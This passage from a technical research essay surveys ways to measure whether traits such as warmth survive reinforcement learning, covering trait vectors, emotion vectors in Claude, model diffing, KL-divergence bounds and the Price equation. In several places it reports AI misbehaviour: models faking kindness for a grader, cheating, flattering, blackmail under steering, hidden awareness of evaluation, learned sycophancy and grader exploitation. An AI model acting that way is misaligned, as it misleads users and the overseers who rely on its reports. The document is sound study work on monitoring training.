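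h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

which leaves the activation alone if its reading is above τ and otherwise raises the reading exactly to τ. Harmful replies became much less common, with little loss of ability. Since the intervention only restored a level that the model often reached by itself, the result is good evidence that the direction affects behaviour in realistic conversations. But the axis measures how closely the model resembles its default assistant, so a developer whose default assistant was cold could hold the reading steady and preserve the coldness. The gradual fall also means that readings from single messages could miss a trait that gives way in long conversations.

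### Does the vector track a performance?

The usual prompts for extracting a trait vector ask the model to play a character. The resulting vector contains whatever distinguishes playing a warm character from playing a cold one, which may include exaggeration that the model's ordinary warmth lacks. This seriously limits the vector's use in telling whether a model has kept a trait or is imitating it. A reward-seeking model that acts warm would also be playing a character, and its reading along the vector could stay as high as that of a model whose warmth had survived.

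There is some direct evidence that a trait's vector depends on how researchers elicit the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil from descriptions of Alex, dialogues in which he speaks, and short stories. The cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was below 0.5, although each vector increased evil in all three kinds of text. The description vector, for example, raised the evil score by 11.2 points on descriptions, 21.5 on dialogues and 6.7 on stories. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. Steering with the dialogue vector produced very little sadism and more harm justified by ideals, while the description vector produced more attacks on people who had challenged Alex.

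By contrast, the choice of judge made little difference. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the new vectors for all four traits had cosine similarities of at least 0.93 with the old ones. So the vectors are repeatable under a fixed set of prompts, but they may not capture the trait in every setting. Since three ways of eliciting evil gave such different directions, kindness that arises without prompting might lie along another.

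A researcher could check this by collecting the model's replies to ordinary requests, with no instruction about character, and having people sort them into kinder and less kind groups. The researcher would match the groups for subject and length, then test whether the role-play vector separates them. If it does, the vector captures more than a response to instructions. However, some of the kind replies could still be aimed at a grader rather than motivated by concern for the user. To tell these motives apart, the researcher would need examples whose cause is already known, perhaps from models deliberately trained to have one motive or the other.

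### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic has tested this kind of vector particularly thoroughly on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters experiencing that emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the mean across all the emotions. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

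The researchers tested whether the vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words by changing only a number in the prompt. In one case, a user reported taking Tylenol for back pain, and the vectors' readings changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. The researchers also gave Claude twelve messages that implied different emotions without naming them, including one from a user whose dog had died that morning. The "loving" vector was active just before Claude's reply to all twelve, which the researchers consider consistent with a tendency to respond with empathy.

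They then compared the vector readings with Claude's choices. Claude chose between every pair of 64 activities in both orders, 4,032 choices in all, and they converted the results into Elo ratings. An activity's rating had a correlation of 0.71 with its reading on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with its reading on "hostile". Steering with the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between how well a vector predicted preferences and how much it changed them was 0.85, so the readings and the causal check agree closely here. In other parts of the study, the vectors affected how often Claude flattered users, cheated on tasks or resorted to blackmail.

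The emotion vectors would still be a poor measure of lasting care. Sofroniew and colleagues, who do not claim that Claude feels anything, found that the vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text, even if it belongs to someone other than the assistant. A message about thirty years of happy marriage can activate "loving" because the user loves their spouse. The vectors do not by themselves track the assistant's own emotional state from one token to the next, though the model can work it out from earlier tokens. A researcher comparing checkpoints would therefore need to take readings at the same point in every conversation and include messages in which the user expresses no affection.

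### Comparing checkpoints without naming a trait

A trait vector can show changes only in a trait that someone has chosen to measure. Model diffing compares two versions of a model more broadly. Anthropic likens it to software that shows a programmer which 50 lines have changed in a million-line program, and notes that researchers have used it to find hidden backdoors and unwanted behaviour after finetuning.

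Many of these comparisons use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might correspond to apologies, sarcasm or medical advice. Researchers run both checkpoints on the same prompts and look for features whose activity differs. The dictionary makes the changes easier to interpret, but the comparison misses any change the dictionary doesn't capture, and a dictionary trained on one checkpoint may fit another badly.

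The features that change most are also not always the ones that most affect behaviour. In December 2025, OpenAI compared two ways of finding the features behind misaligned behaviour in a finetuned model. One selected the 100 features whose activity differed most from that of a well-behaved model, and the other estimated how much each feature contributed to the misaligned responses. When the researchers steered the model with each feature, they found that more of the features chosen by the second method could increase or reduce misalignment. Similarly, a feature for sympathy could become much less active during reinforcement learning without making the model's replies less kind.

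Researchers can also compare individual neurons, which doesn't require training a dictionary. In Llama and Qwen assistants, switching off about 0.1 per cent of a certain type of neuron, chosen for responding differently to harmful and harmless requests, reduces refusals by more than half. The base models already contain similar neurons, but changing their activity affects only the content of the text, not whether the model refuses. Later training apparently caused an existing distinction to control refusal. If kindness works in the same way, finding its neurons in a checkpoint would not show that they still affect how the model treats users.

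In a newer approach, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. They might also show whether a model that replies kindly is thinking about the user or about a test. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

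### How reliable are these tools?

Developers want such tools partly because a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Over the past year, his team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that can improve safety within 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

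Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Tracking a trait is in one respect more demanding than monitoring, because comparing checkpoints requires the tool's errors to stay constant, as it does with a judge model. A monitor that catches half of all dangerous actions is still useful if other safeguards catch most of the rest. Training changes the activations these tools read, so their errors may change too. Their readings would also become less reliable if training rewarded them, as a judge's scores would.

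Researchers could measure these errors on models whose traits they have changed on purpose, starting with the warm and cold models that Ibrahim and colleagues made by finetuning. If a warmth vector from the original model ranked those models correctly, researchers would have some reason to trust it after a similar amount of training. To trust it after reinforcement learning, they would need to make warmer and colder versions of the final checkpoint and check whether the same vector still ranked them correctly.

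## What does distance from the base model say about a trait?

Researchers measure distance by comparing the probabilities that two checkpoints give to the same text. This covers every trait at once, including those nobody thought to name. It also avoids relying on judge models and trait vectors, which measure one trait at a time and whose errors can change as the model trains. However, the result is a single number, which doesn't show what changed or whether the change was for the worse.

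### Computing the distance

KL divergence compares the probabilities that a checkpoint π and a reference model π₀ give to each possible response y to a prompt:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The sum runs over all responses. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability.

Nobody can add up all possible responses, so researchers estimate the sum. They sample responses from π, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the differences. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the difference is also a sum over tokens. For a three-token reply it might look like this:

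| Token | Probability under checkpoint | Probability under reference | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
| sounds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| hard | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |

The total is 0.47 nats. A single response can give a negative total, but the average over many responses approaches the true KL, which is never negative. A common alternative, K3, replaces each token's log ratio with r − 1 − log r, where r is the reference's probability divided by the checkpoint's. Here that gives 0.19, 0 and 0.03. K3 is never negative for any token, and the added r − 1 averages zero over the checkpoint's own samples, so it doesn't change the overall average. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) confirms that both estimators have the right average.

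KL estimators are less interchangeable as training penalties. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that putting the plain log ratio into the loss has the same average effect as using no penalty. So a team's report that it trained with a KL penalty isn't enough to establish that anything kept the model near its reference.

The size of the distance also depends on whether it is measured per token or per response. A difference of only 0.004 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over a 500-token response. Those 2 nats could instead come almost entirely from one token, such as the one that determines whether a reply opens with sympathy. Research in 2023 and 2024 found that alignment training mostly changes a few tokens, though that was before long runs of RLVR became common.

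### The two directions

KL depends on which model generates the responses. Reverse KL, the version above, averages over responses sampled from the trained checkpoint, while forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), uses responses sampled from the reference.

Suppose the reference model gives a caring reply half the time and the trained checkpoint does so 1 per cent of the time, with no other change. Forward KL is 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64. If the caring reply disappears completely, forward KL becomes infinite, while reverse KL rises only to 0.69. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that forward KL grows without limit as the checkpoint's probability of giving any group of the reference model's responses approaches zero.

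Forward KL is therefore better at detecting a lost behaviour. It is also convenient because a researcher can sample responses from the reference once, store them, and score them with every later checkpoint. Training penalties generally use reverse KL, since reinforcement learning already produces samples from the current model. *ARMOR* (2026), which tracks both directions, points out that a model can collapse onto a few of the reference's existing responses with little reverse-KL penalty.

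### Choosing the reference

Distance from the base model reflects all the training that made the model an assistant, and much of that change is in format. Distance from the SFT checkpoint reflects only preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, and distance from the checkpoint just before RLVR reflects only RLVR. The pre-RLVR checkpoint is usually the right reference for measuring whether a trait survived reinforcement learning.

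Training code may measure distance from a model other than the base model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO setup penalised distance from a fixed model, such as the SFT checkpoint, while later variants can use the current model instead.

A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the one before it can miss the loss of most of a trait, because each change looks small. Suppose caring replies fall from 90 to 10 per cent in eight steps of ten points each. The KL divergence for each step is below 0.05 nats, and the eight add up to about 0.22 nats, but the KL divergence between the first checkpoint and the last is 1.76 nats.

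### What a small distance guarantees

If the distance is small enough, no trait can have changed much on the prompts where it was measured. The argument has two steps. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of responses. If a trait score lies between 0 and 1, its average can't differ between the models by more than δ. Pinsker's inequality then limits δ to √(KL/2), so

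|change in trait level| ≤ √(KL/2)

This also holds when both sides are averages over the same prompts, because an average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* to bound how much accuracy a model can lose on earlier tasks.

At a KL of 0.02 nats per response, the average trait score can change by at most ten points on a 100-point scale. The limit rises to 50 points at 0.5 nats and 100 points at 2 nats, where it rules nothing out. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of 93 points at 2 nats, which is only slightly more useful.

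Unlike a judge's score, the guarantee holds however biased the judge is, as long as the same judge scores both checkpoints. It also holds for both directions of KL, so a researcher can use whichever is smaller. But it only shows that the checkpoint behaves like its reference. If the reference was kind because it expected a grader to reward kindness, a checkpoint at a distance of zero will be kind in the same situations, and the distance won't show why.

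### When rare prompts hide a loss

Averaging over prompts is where the guarantee most easily misleads. Suppose that 1 per cent of prompts call for care, and that on those prompts the caring reply falls from 90 to 10 per cent. If nothing else changes, the KL on those prompts is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats

Suppose a trained model's KL divergence from the base model is zero except on the 1 per cent of prompts that call for care, and averages just under 0.02 nats over all prompts. By Pinsker's inequality, the average trait level fell by less than ten points. It actually fell by only 0.8 points, because so few prompts called for care. But on those prompts it fell by 80 points, so the model stopped showing care in most of the situations that needed it.

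If a group of prompts makes up a share w of all prompts, the overall KL guarantees only that the change within that group is at most √(KL/(2w)). For a group that makes up 1 per cent of prompts, guaranteeing a change of at most ten percentage points would require an overall KL below 0.0002 nats. It is far easier to collect prompts that call for care and measure the KL on those alone.

The KL that developers log during training has a more serious limitation, because they measure it only on the training prompts. A run on mathematics problems might include no distressed users, so the logged KL would not measure how the model's replies to them had changed. Luo and colleagues make the same point about accuracy. They say that the distance on earlier tasks limits forgetting, and that distance on the current task is a good substitute only if the two kinds of prompt are similar.

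### When the distance is large and the trait is intact

Readers are at least as likely to make the opposite error of treating a large KL divergence as evidence that a trait has changed. Suppose that reinforcement learning raises the share of replies that open with a bulleted summary from 5 to 95 per cent. That alone gives a KL divergence of at least 2.65 nats, so the bound places no limit on the change in warmth, even if every reply is as warm as before. Longer reasoning also raises the divergence, because small differences add up over thousands of tokens.

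A trait can move back towards its starting level while the model moves further away. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, tested checkpoints of four small assistants during further training on mathematics or code. With SFT, some measures, including sycophancy, worsened early and then partly recovered, but the models' internal representations kept moving away from their starting point. The study measured this movement as distance between activations, not as KL divergence. Still, a recovered score may not mean that the model has returned to its original state.

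Because the KL is a sum over tokens, researchers can reduce the problem by totaling the KL from formatting tokens separately from the rest. They can also give both models the same opening, including any bullets, and compare only what follows. Neither method shows that the remaining difference concerns a trait, but both could help explain a large total.

### Does distance predict forgetting?

The bound describes the worst case, and typical behaviour might be more regular. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that it is. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO and no KL penalty, then tested the resulting models on unrelated benchmarks. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models often lost a lot.

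To find out why, the researchers built a toy version with a small network that had learned both to tell odd digits from even ones and to classify pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Then they tested how well various measures of change predicted the forgetting:

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
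|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

KL on the new task surprisingly predicts losses on old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanism to explain this. The relationship was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71) than in the toy network (R² = 0.96). Lambert quotes the higher figure for "several training flavors of RL and SFT", but it comes from the toy network.

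Shenfeld and colleagues attribute GRPO's advantage to the fact that reinforcement learning samples from the model itself. With an all-or-nothing reward, the closest distribution that always succeeds, measured by reverse KL, is the model's own successful responses in their original proportions. They prove that, in an idealised setting, reinforcement learning converges to the closest successful model it can represent. SFT instead pulls the model towards whatever responses are in the training data, which may be far from its own. In the toy task, SFT on labels chosen to minimise KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

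This is encouraging for any trait that doesn't affect the chance of success, but even the closest solution can still be far from the base model. A model that initially succeeds a quarter of the time must move at least log 4, or 1.39 nats, to succeed every time. At that distance, Pinsker's inequality only limits the change in a trait to at most 83 points on the training prompts.

Later tests have found a weaker relationship between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and some models with a larger KL forgot less. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another, though each correlation came from only six data points.

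Reinforcement learning does not always prevent forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained a vision-language model on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59 per cent, measured straight after each task, to 48 per cent at the end of the sequence. With SFT it fell further, from 63 to 40 per cent.

The comparison with SFT also depends on how carefully researchers tune the SFT run. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two SFT runs on tool use. The one with the lower learning rate and smaller batches scored about one point less on the new task but kept nine points more of the model's earlier performance. A lower learning rate probably also keeps a model closer to its starting point, so this result weakens the case for reinforcement learning more than the case for KL. Most of the losses were on tasks where the model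 had to write a response, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Multiple-choice tests of character might similarly miss a change in what the model writes.

These studies all measured mainly abilities, and losing programming ability is not much like losing warmth. Elcock and colleagues come closer to measuring character, with 15 measures that include truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal, but not warmth or care. RLVR changed the scores by 1.5 points on average, and SFT changed them by 5. Of the 60 combinations of model and measure, RLVR clearly shifted only three, all in Llama 3.1 8B. This is fairly good evidence that moderate RLVR on mathematics and code changes such traits little. But their RLVR runs also had a KL penalty, so the traits may be less stable in runs without one.

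### What a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty subtracts β × KL from the reward, where β sets the penalty's strength. Elcock and colleagues added this penalty to SFT on two three-billion-parameter models. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the average change in their measures fell from 4.7 to 2.3 points. The penalty also reduced improvements, since it discourages every departure from the reference, including good ones.

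A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model can only preserve behaviours that the reference model already has. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that such a penalty protected behaviours present in the starting model better than successes acquired during reinforcement learning. The penalty would therefore protect a trait that the model had from the start better than one it acquired halfway through the run.

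Developers first adopted the KL penalty mainly to limit the damage from flawed reward models. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues showed that if KL grows too large under a flawed reward, true performance begins to fall even as the measured reward rises. They called this overoptimisation, and their result seemed to imply that a low KL would keep a model safe.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this does not always hold. It treats the measured reward as the true value V plus the grader's error X, much like the judge's score discussed earlier. The danger arises when X is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger.

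Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t². About one response in 100 million then has an error above 10,000. If the trained model produces such a response one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, with a KL of about 0.01 nats. With errors above a million, one response in 100,000 is enough for the same gain, and the KL is below 0.0002 nats. The average reward can therefore rise by any amount while the KL approaches zero and V does not improve.

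This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, which implies that at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the average of any trait score between 0 and 1 can change by at most about 0.07. However, a score limited to that range may badly understate the harm in the one reply in 1,000 that exploits the grader.

The result proves that this failure is possible, but conditions in practice may be milder. Kwa and colleagues show that optimising under a KL penalty does increase true value V if errors are light-tailed and independent of V. The two open reward models they examined appeared to be light-tailed, though they doubt that errors are independent of V in practice. The failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, as in RLVR with a reward of 0 or 1, but the rare-prompt problem still can.

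### Recipes that drop the penalty or move the reference

Several recent training recipes have weakened or removed the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues left it out of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning to allow larger updates, and report that leaving it out caused neither overoptimisation nor instability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes varying its strength by subject, with a weak penalty or none for mathematics.

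Other teams have found that they need the penalty. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, reports that without it the model's outputs lost their variety and the reward eventually crashed. A weak penalty may not be enough, however. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a run with a coefficient of 0.001 still collapsed after about 900 steps, perhaps because the penalty limits the average deviation but not the extreme updates that individual responses can cause. The reasons given in all four cases concern stability and task performance, so any effect on character is a side effect.

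A compromise is to keep the penalty but update the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long run in which the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and slowed learning. The researchers periodically replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the model being trained, which let the model keep improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that such resets worked better than gradually weakening the penalty.

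*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that a penalty for moving away from the original model must be weak if the model is to improve much. A weak penalty doesn't stop the model from losing some of the correct solutions it could once produce. If training uses resets and each stage is accurate enough, the model can keep those solutions and still reach the best performance. But the proof covers only responses that earn the reward, so it doesn't show that a trait the reward ignores, such as kindness, would survive.

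After a reset, the penalty limits only how far the model moves from the latest snapshot, so a trait could disappear in small steps, as in the eight-step example. A developer who uses resets should save the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and keep measuring the model's distance from it.

### Distance between weights

Comparing the weights requires no prompts, but the size of the change is a poor guide to behaviour. In the toy task, it predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Joshi and colleagues tracked three standard measures of how far the weights had moved and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

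Counting how many weights changed can also mislead. Earlier research suggested that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a network. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this pattern in their own models to a number format, bfloat16, which rounds away very small updates. With a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the changes were no longer sparse.

Which weights move seems to matter more than how far they move in total. Luo and colleagues reduced forgetting by discouraging changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks. Final accuracy was 67 per cent, compared with 56 per cent when they protected the same number of random weights.

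A direction in weight space could be more informative than a distance. To find one for warmth, a researcher would finetune one copy of the starting checkpoint on warm replies and another on cold replies to the same prompts, then subtract the cold copy's weights from the warm copy's. The cosine between this direction and the weight change caused by reinforcement learning would indicate whether training had moved the model towards the warm copy or the cold one. As with activation directions, the two sets of replies would have to differ only in warmth. The researcher would also need a causal check, such as adding a small multiple of the direction to the weights and testing whether the replies become warmer.

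## How much of a change in a trait is due to the reward?

Reinforcement learning can make a model colder even if nothing in the reward concerns tone. Trait scores and distances measure such a change, but they don't connect it to the responses that training made more or less likely. Part of that connection comes from an equation George Price introduced in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the same equation for the change in a language model between two checkpoints.

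In reinforcement learning, a trait that the reward doesn't target can become more or less common because the responses that show it gain or lose probability. Soubki and colleagues call this trait hitchhiking. Animal breeding has an equivalent effect. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations they also had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats.

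### The Price equation between two checkpoints

For any response to a fixed set of prompts, let ω be the later checkpoint's probability of giving it divided by the earlier checkpoint's. A response that has become half as likely has ω = 0.5. As before, s is the response's trait score and the trait level T is the average score. Write E for an average over the earlier checkpoint's responses, E′ for an average over the later one's, and Δs for any change in the score of one and the same response. Then

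ΔT = E′[s + Δs] − E[s]

= E[ω(s + Δs)] − E[s]

= (E[ωs] − E[s]) + E[ωΔs]

= Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The second line replaces the later checkpoint's responses with the earlier one's, weighted by how much more or less likely each response has become. In the last line, ω averages 1 because each checkpoint's probabilities add up to 1, so the bracket equals E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s], which is the covariance of ω and s. The derivation assumes that the later checkpoint never gives a response that was impossible for the earlier one.

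The selection term, Cov(ω, s), is positive if responses with high trait scores have become more likely and negative if they have become less likely. The transmission term, E[ωΔs], covers changes in the scores themselves.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's replies are warm, with a score of 1, and the rest score 0. The reward depends only on correct answers. Warm replies run into the length limit slightly more often, so they are correct less often, and training makes each of them 10 per cent less likely:

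| Reply | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Not warm | 0.60 | 1.067 | 0.64 |

The covariance is 0.36 − 1 × 0.40 = −0.04, which is exactly the fall in the trait level. The reward never mentions warmth.

For a yes-or-no trait like this one, the selection term can also be written as

Cov(ω, s) = T(1 − T)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ is the average ω of replies with the trait and ω₀ that of replies without it. Here that is 0.4 × 0.6 × (−0.167), or −0.04 again. If 99 per cent of the replies had been warm, the same gap between ω₁ and ω₀ would have lowered the level by less than 0.2 percentage points. A steady score near the top of the scale is therefore weak evidence that training puts no pressure on the trait.

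### When transmission matters

Transmission is zero for any trait, such as kindness, that a judge scores from the text alone, because the same reply gets the same score whichever checkpoint wrote it. This holds only if the judge stays the same. Switching to a stricter judge would change the scores, and that change would appear in the equation as transmission.

Readings from a model's activations are different, because training can change the activations that a given text produces. Suppose warm replies initially have a reading of 1.0 along a warmth vector and the others have 0.2, so the average is 0.52. Training changes the probabilities as in the table and also lowers the reading of each warm reply to 0.8. The new average is

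0.36 × 0.8 + 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.416

Selection accounts for 0.032 of the total fall of 0.104, and transmission accounts for the other 0.072. More than two-thirds of the fall is therefore not due to the model writing fewer warm replies. That part might come from a weaker internal response to warmth, or only from a rotation of the direction that represents warmth, and the equation can't be used to distinguish between the two.

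### Learning to copy wrong hints

The main experiment concerns a narrow form of sycophancy. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on arithmetic questions with four options. Each prompt included a hint such as "My guess is B," except for one group of models trained without hints. They varied how often the hints were correct, from 10 to 90 per cent. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 for anything else, regardless of the hint. They ran each condition with three random seeds for 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question.

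Every checkpoint answered 512 new questions in the sycophancy test, once with each of two wrong hints. The score is the probability of choosing a particular wrong option when the hint recommends it, minus the probability of choosing the same option when the hint recommends another wrong one. A model that always answers B, guesses at random or gets the arithmetic right scores 0, and one that always copies the hint scores 1.

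| Correct hints in training | Runs that came to follow almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| None given, 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 in each condition |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a hint chosen at random would be right 25 per cent of the time, so hints with that accuracy contain no information. When hints are right 75 per cent of the time, a model that copies them earns three-quarters of the available reward without doing any arithmetic. Learning the arithmetic would still earn more, since the models trained without hints answered 99 per cent of questions correctly.

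GRPO may partly explain why some models ended up with the worse strategy. When all the responses to a question earn the same reward, that question provides no training signal, so training does little to change a model that nearly always copies the hint. A KL penalty might also have slowed the change, but the runs didn't use one.

The questions and the reward rule were the same in every condition, so the comparison between conditions is good evidence that useful hints caused the sycophancy. But one of the three models trained with useful hints was unaffected even at 90 per cent, so a developer who ran the training once could easily have concluded that it was harmless.

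It is debatable whether this counts as hitchhiking, because copying a correct hint is itself a way to earn reward, whereas floppy ears did nothing to get a fox chosen for breeding. A toy simulation in the same study is a purer example, because the trait played no part in the reward. The simulation had 512 prompts with 16 possible responses to each, and a hidden quality determined how likely each response was to earn reward. The trait rose when the researchers made it more common among high-quality responses and fell when they made it less common, while the reward improved in exactly the same way in both cases.

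### Why the estimates match so closely

In the hint experiment, the researchers estimated the covariance at every update and added up the estimates. Averaged over seeds, the total differed from the directly measured change by less than 0.016 in every condition.

The Price equation is an identity, so for a trait read from text, it would hold exactly for any update, including a random one, if researchers could average over all possible responses. This accuracy therefore confirms that about 1,000 sampled responses per prompt version were enough to estimate the covariance, but it doesn't test any theory of why models become sycophantic.

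The method does make very small changes easier to measure. Suppose ω has a standard deviation of 0.1 across responses and a correlation of 0.1 with warmth, and 40 per cent of responses are warm. One update then raises the trait level by about 0.005. With separate samples of 1,000 responses from each checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022, which is too large to detect the change. The standard error of the covariance is only about 0.0015, because both checkpoints assign probabilities to the same responses. A researcher could use the method to find which updates made a model colder.

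The advantage disappears when the checkpoints are far apart. If log ω is roughly normally distributed and the forward KL from the earlier checkpoint to the later one is K nats, then N responses provide about as much information as N × e^(−2K) equally weighted ones. At 0.01 nats almost nothing is lost, but at 2 nats, 1,000 responses provide only about as much information as 18. Longer responses increase the loss. In the hint experiment, Soubki and colleagues capped responses at 56 tokens and saved a checkpoint after every update, which few public releases do.

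Estimates based on the earlier checkpoint's responses can also miss new behaviour. If a type of response goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, a sample of 1,000 responses from the earlier checkpoint will almost certainly contain none, so the estimated change will be zero when the true change is about one percentage point. Over a long training run, it is simpler and safer to test the first and last checkpoints directly.

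### Following features inside the model

A second experiment applied the equation to activations. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B-Base on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked 15 features from a sparse autoencoder at layer 12. They chose five features whose activity correlated positively with correct answers before training, five that correlated negatively and five with almost no correlation. Training changed only the layers after layer 12, so the same text always produced the same readings and transmission had to be zero.

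Across three runs of 20 updates, the predicted and observed changes per update had a correlation of 0.98, and the slope of the line relating them was 1.02. As with the hints, the identity implies a close match. Because the researchers froze the early layers, the experiment also couldn't test the transmission term, which would be the harder part in ordinary training. They acknowledge that freezing layers may be impractical in real runs.

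Correlations measured before training generally predicted the direction of change. Features associated with correct answers became more active, those associated with wrong answers became less active, and the controls ended up close to where they started. Most features stopped changing after three to five updates, although the model's mathematics continued to improve, so the initial correlation is of little use for predicting how far a trait will move.

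A developer could try the same check for warmth before an expensive run by collecting several responses to each training problem, scoring each response for correctness and warmth, and computing the correlation between the two scores. The features in this experiment were chosen from thousands of candidates for having the most extreme correlations with correctness, about 0.25 or −0.38. The correlation for warmth may be much weaker, which would make its sign a less reliable guide.

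### From reweighting to reward

The selection term measures how much of a change in a trait comes from some responses becoming more likely than others. It can include changes the reward didn't cause, because ω depends on everything in the update.

In an idealised case, the connection is simple. Suppose training changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage A, so that ω = 1 + ηA, where η is the size of the update. Then, for a trait read from text,

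ΔT = η × Cov(A, s)

If 40 per cent of replies are warm, and warm replies are correct 50 per cent of the time and other replies 60 per cent, the average advantage is about −0.12 for warm replies and +0.08 for the rest. The covariance between advantage and warmth is then about −0.048. An η of 0.83 would produce the fall of 0.04 in the earlier example, though real training would spread that fall over many small updates.

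Actual updates are messier, because a KL penalty may pull probabilities back towards the reference model and the advantages come from a small random sample of responses. The researcher usually also measures the trait on prompts that never appear in training. For example, a run on mathematics doesn't score replies to distressed users, so those replies have no advantage values. Their ω can still differ from 1, because training on mathematics changes the weights that also produce those replies. "Selection" is a slightly misleading word for this spillover, since the reward was never used to select among those replies.

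One way to isolate the reward's effect would be to repeat an update from the same checkpoint with the rewards shuffled among the responses to each prompt. Shuffling keeps the size of the rewards the same but breaks their connection with what the model wrote. If the real update lowers warmth by 0.005 and shuffled updates lower it by 0.001 on average, about 0.004 of the drop is due to which responses earned high rewards. Because later updates depend on earlier ones, a whole run would need its own control, such as the runs with uninformative hints.

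Even if the reward changed a trait, the trait may not have helped to earn it. The trait may have hitchhiked, changing only because it was correlated with something that did help. The long-tailed widowbird, which Soubki and colleagues use to illustrate hitchhiking, is evidently not an example of it. They argue that a longer tail doesn't itself give a male more surviving descendants, but in the 1982 experiment they cite, Malte Andersson glued extra feathers to some males' tails, and those males had more success in mating. A comparable experiment on a language model would give half of its responses a warm opening sentence and the other half a neutral one, then compare how often each half reaches the correct answer. If there is no difference, warmth is only correlated with something else that affects success, and changing the training problems might break that correlation.

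Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo, which studies how AI models come to pursue hidden goals, developed the framework with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They verified it empirically across different models and reinforcement learning pipelines.

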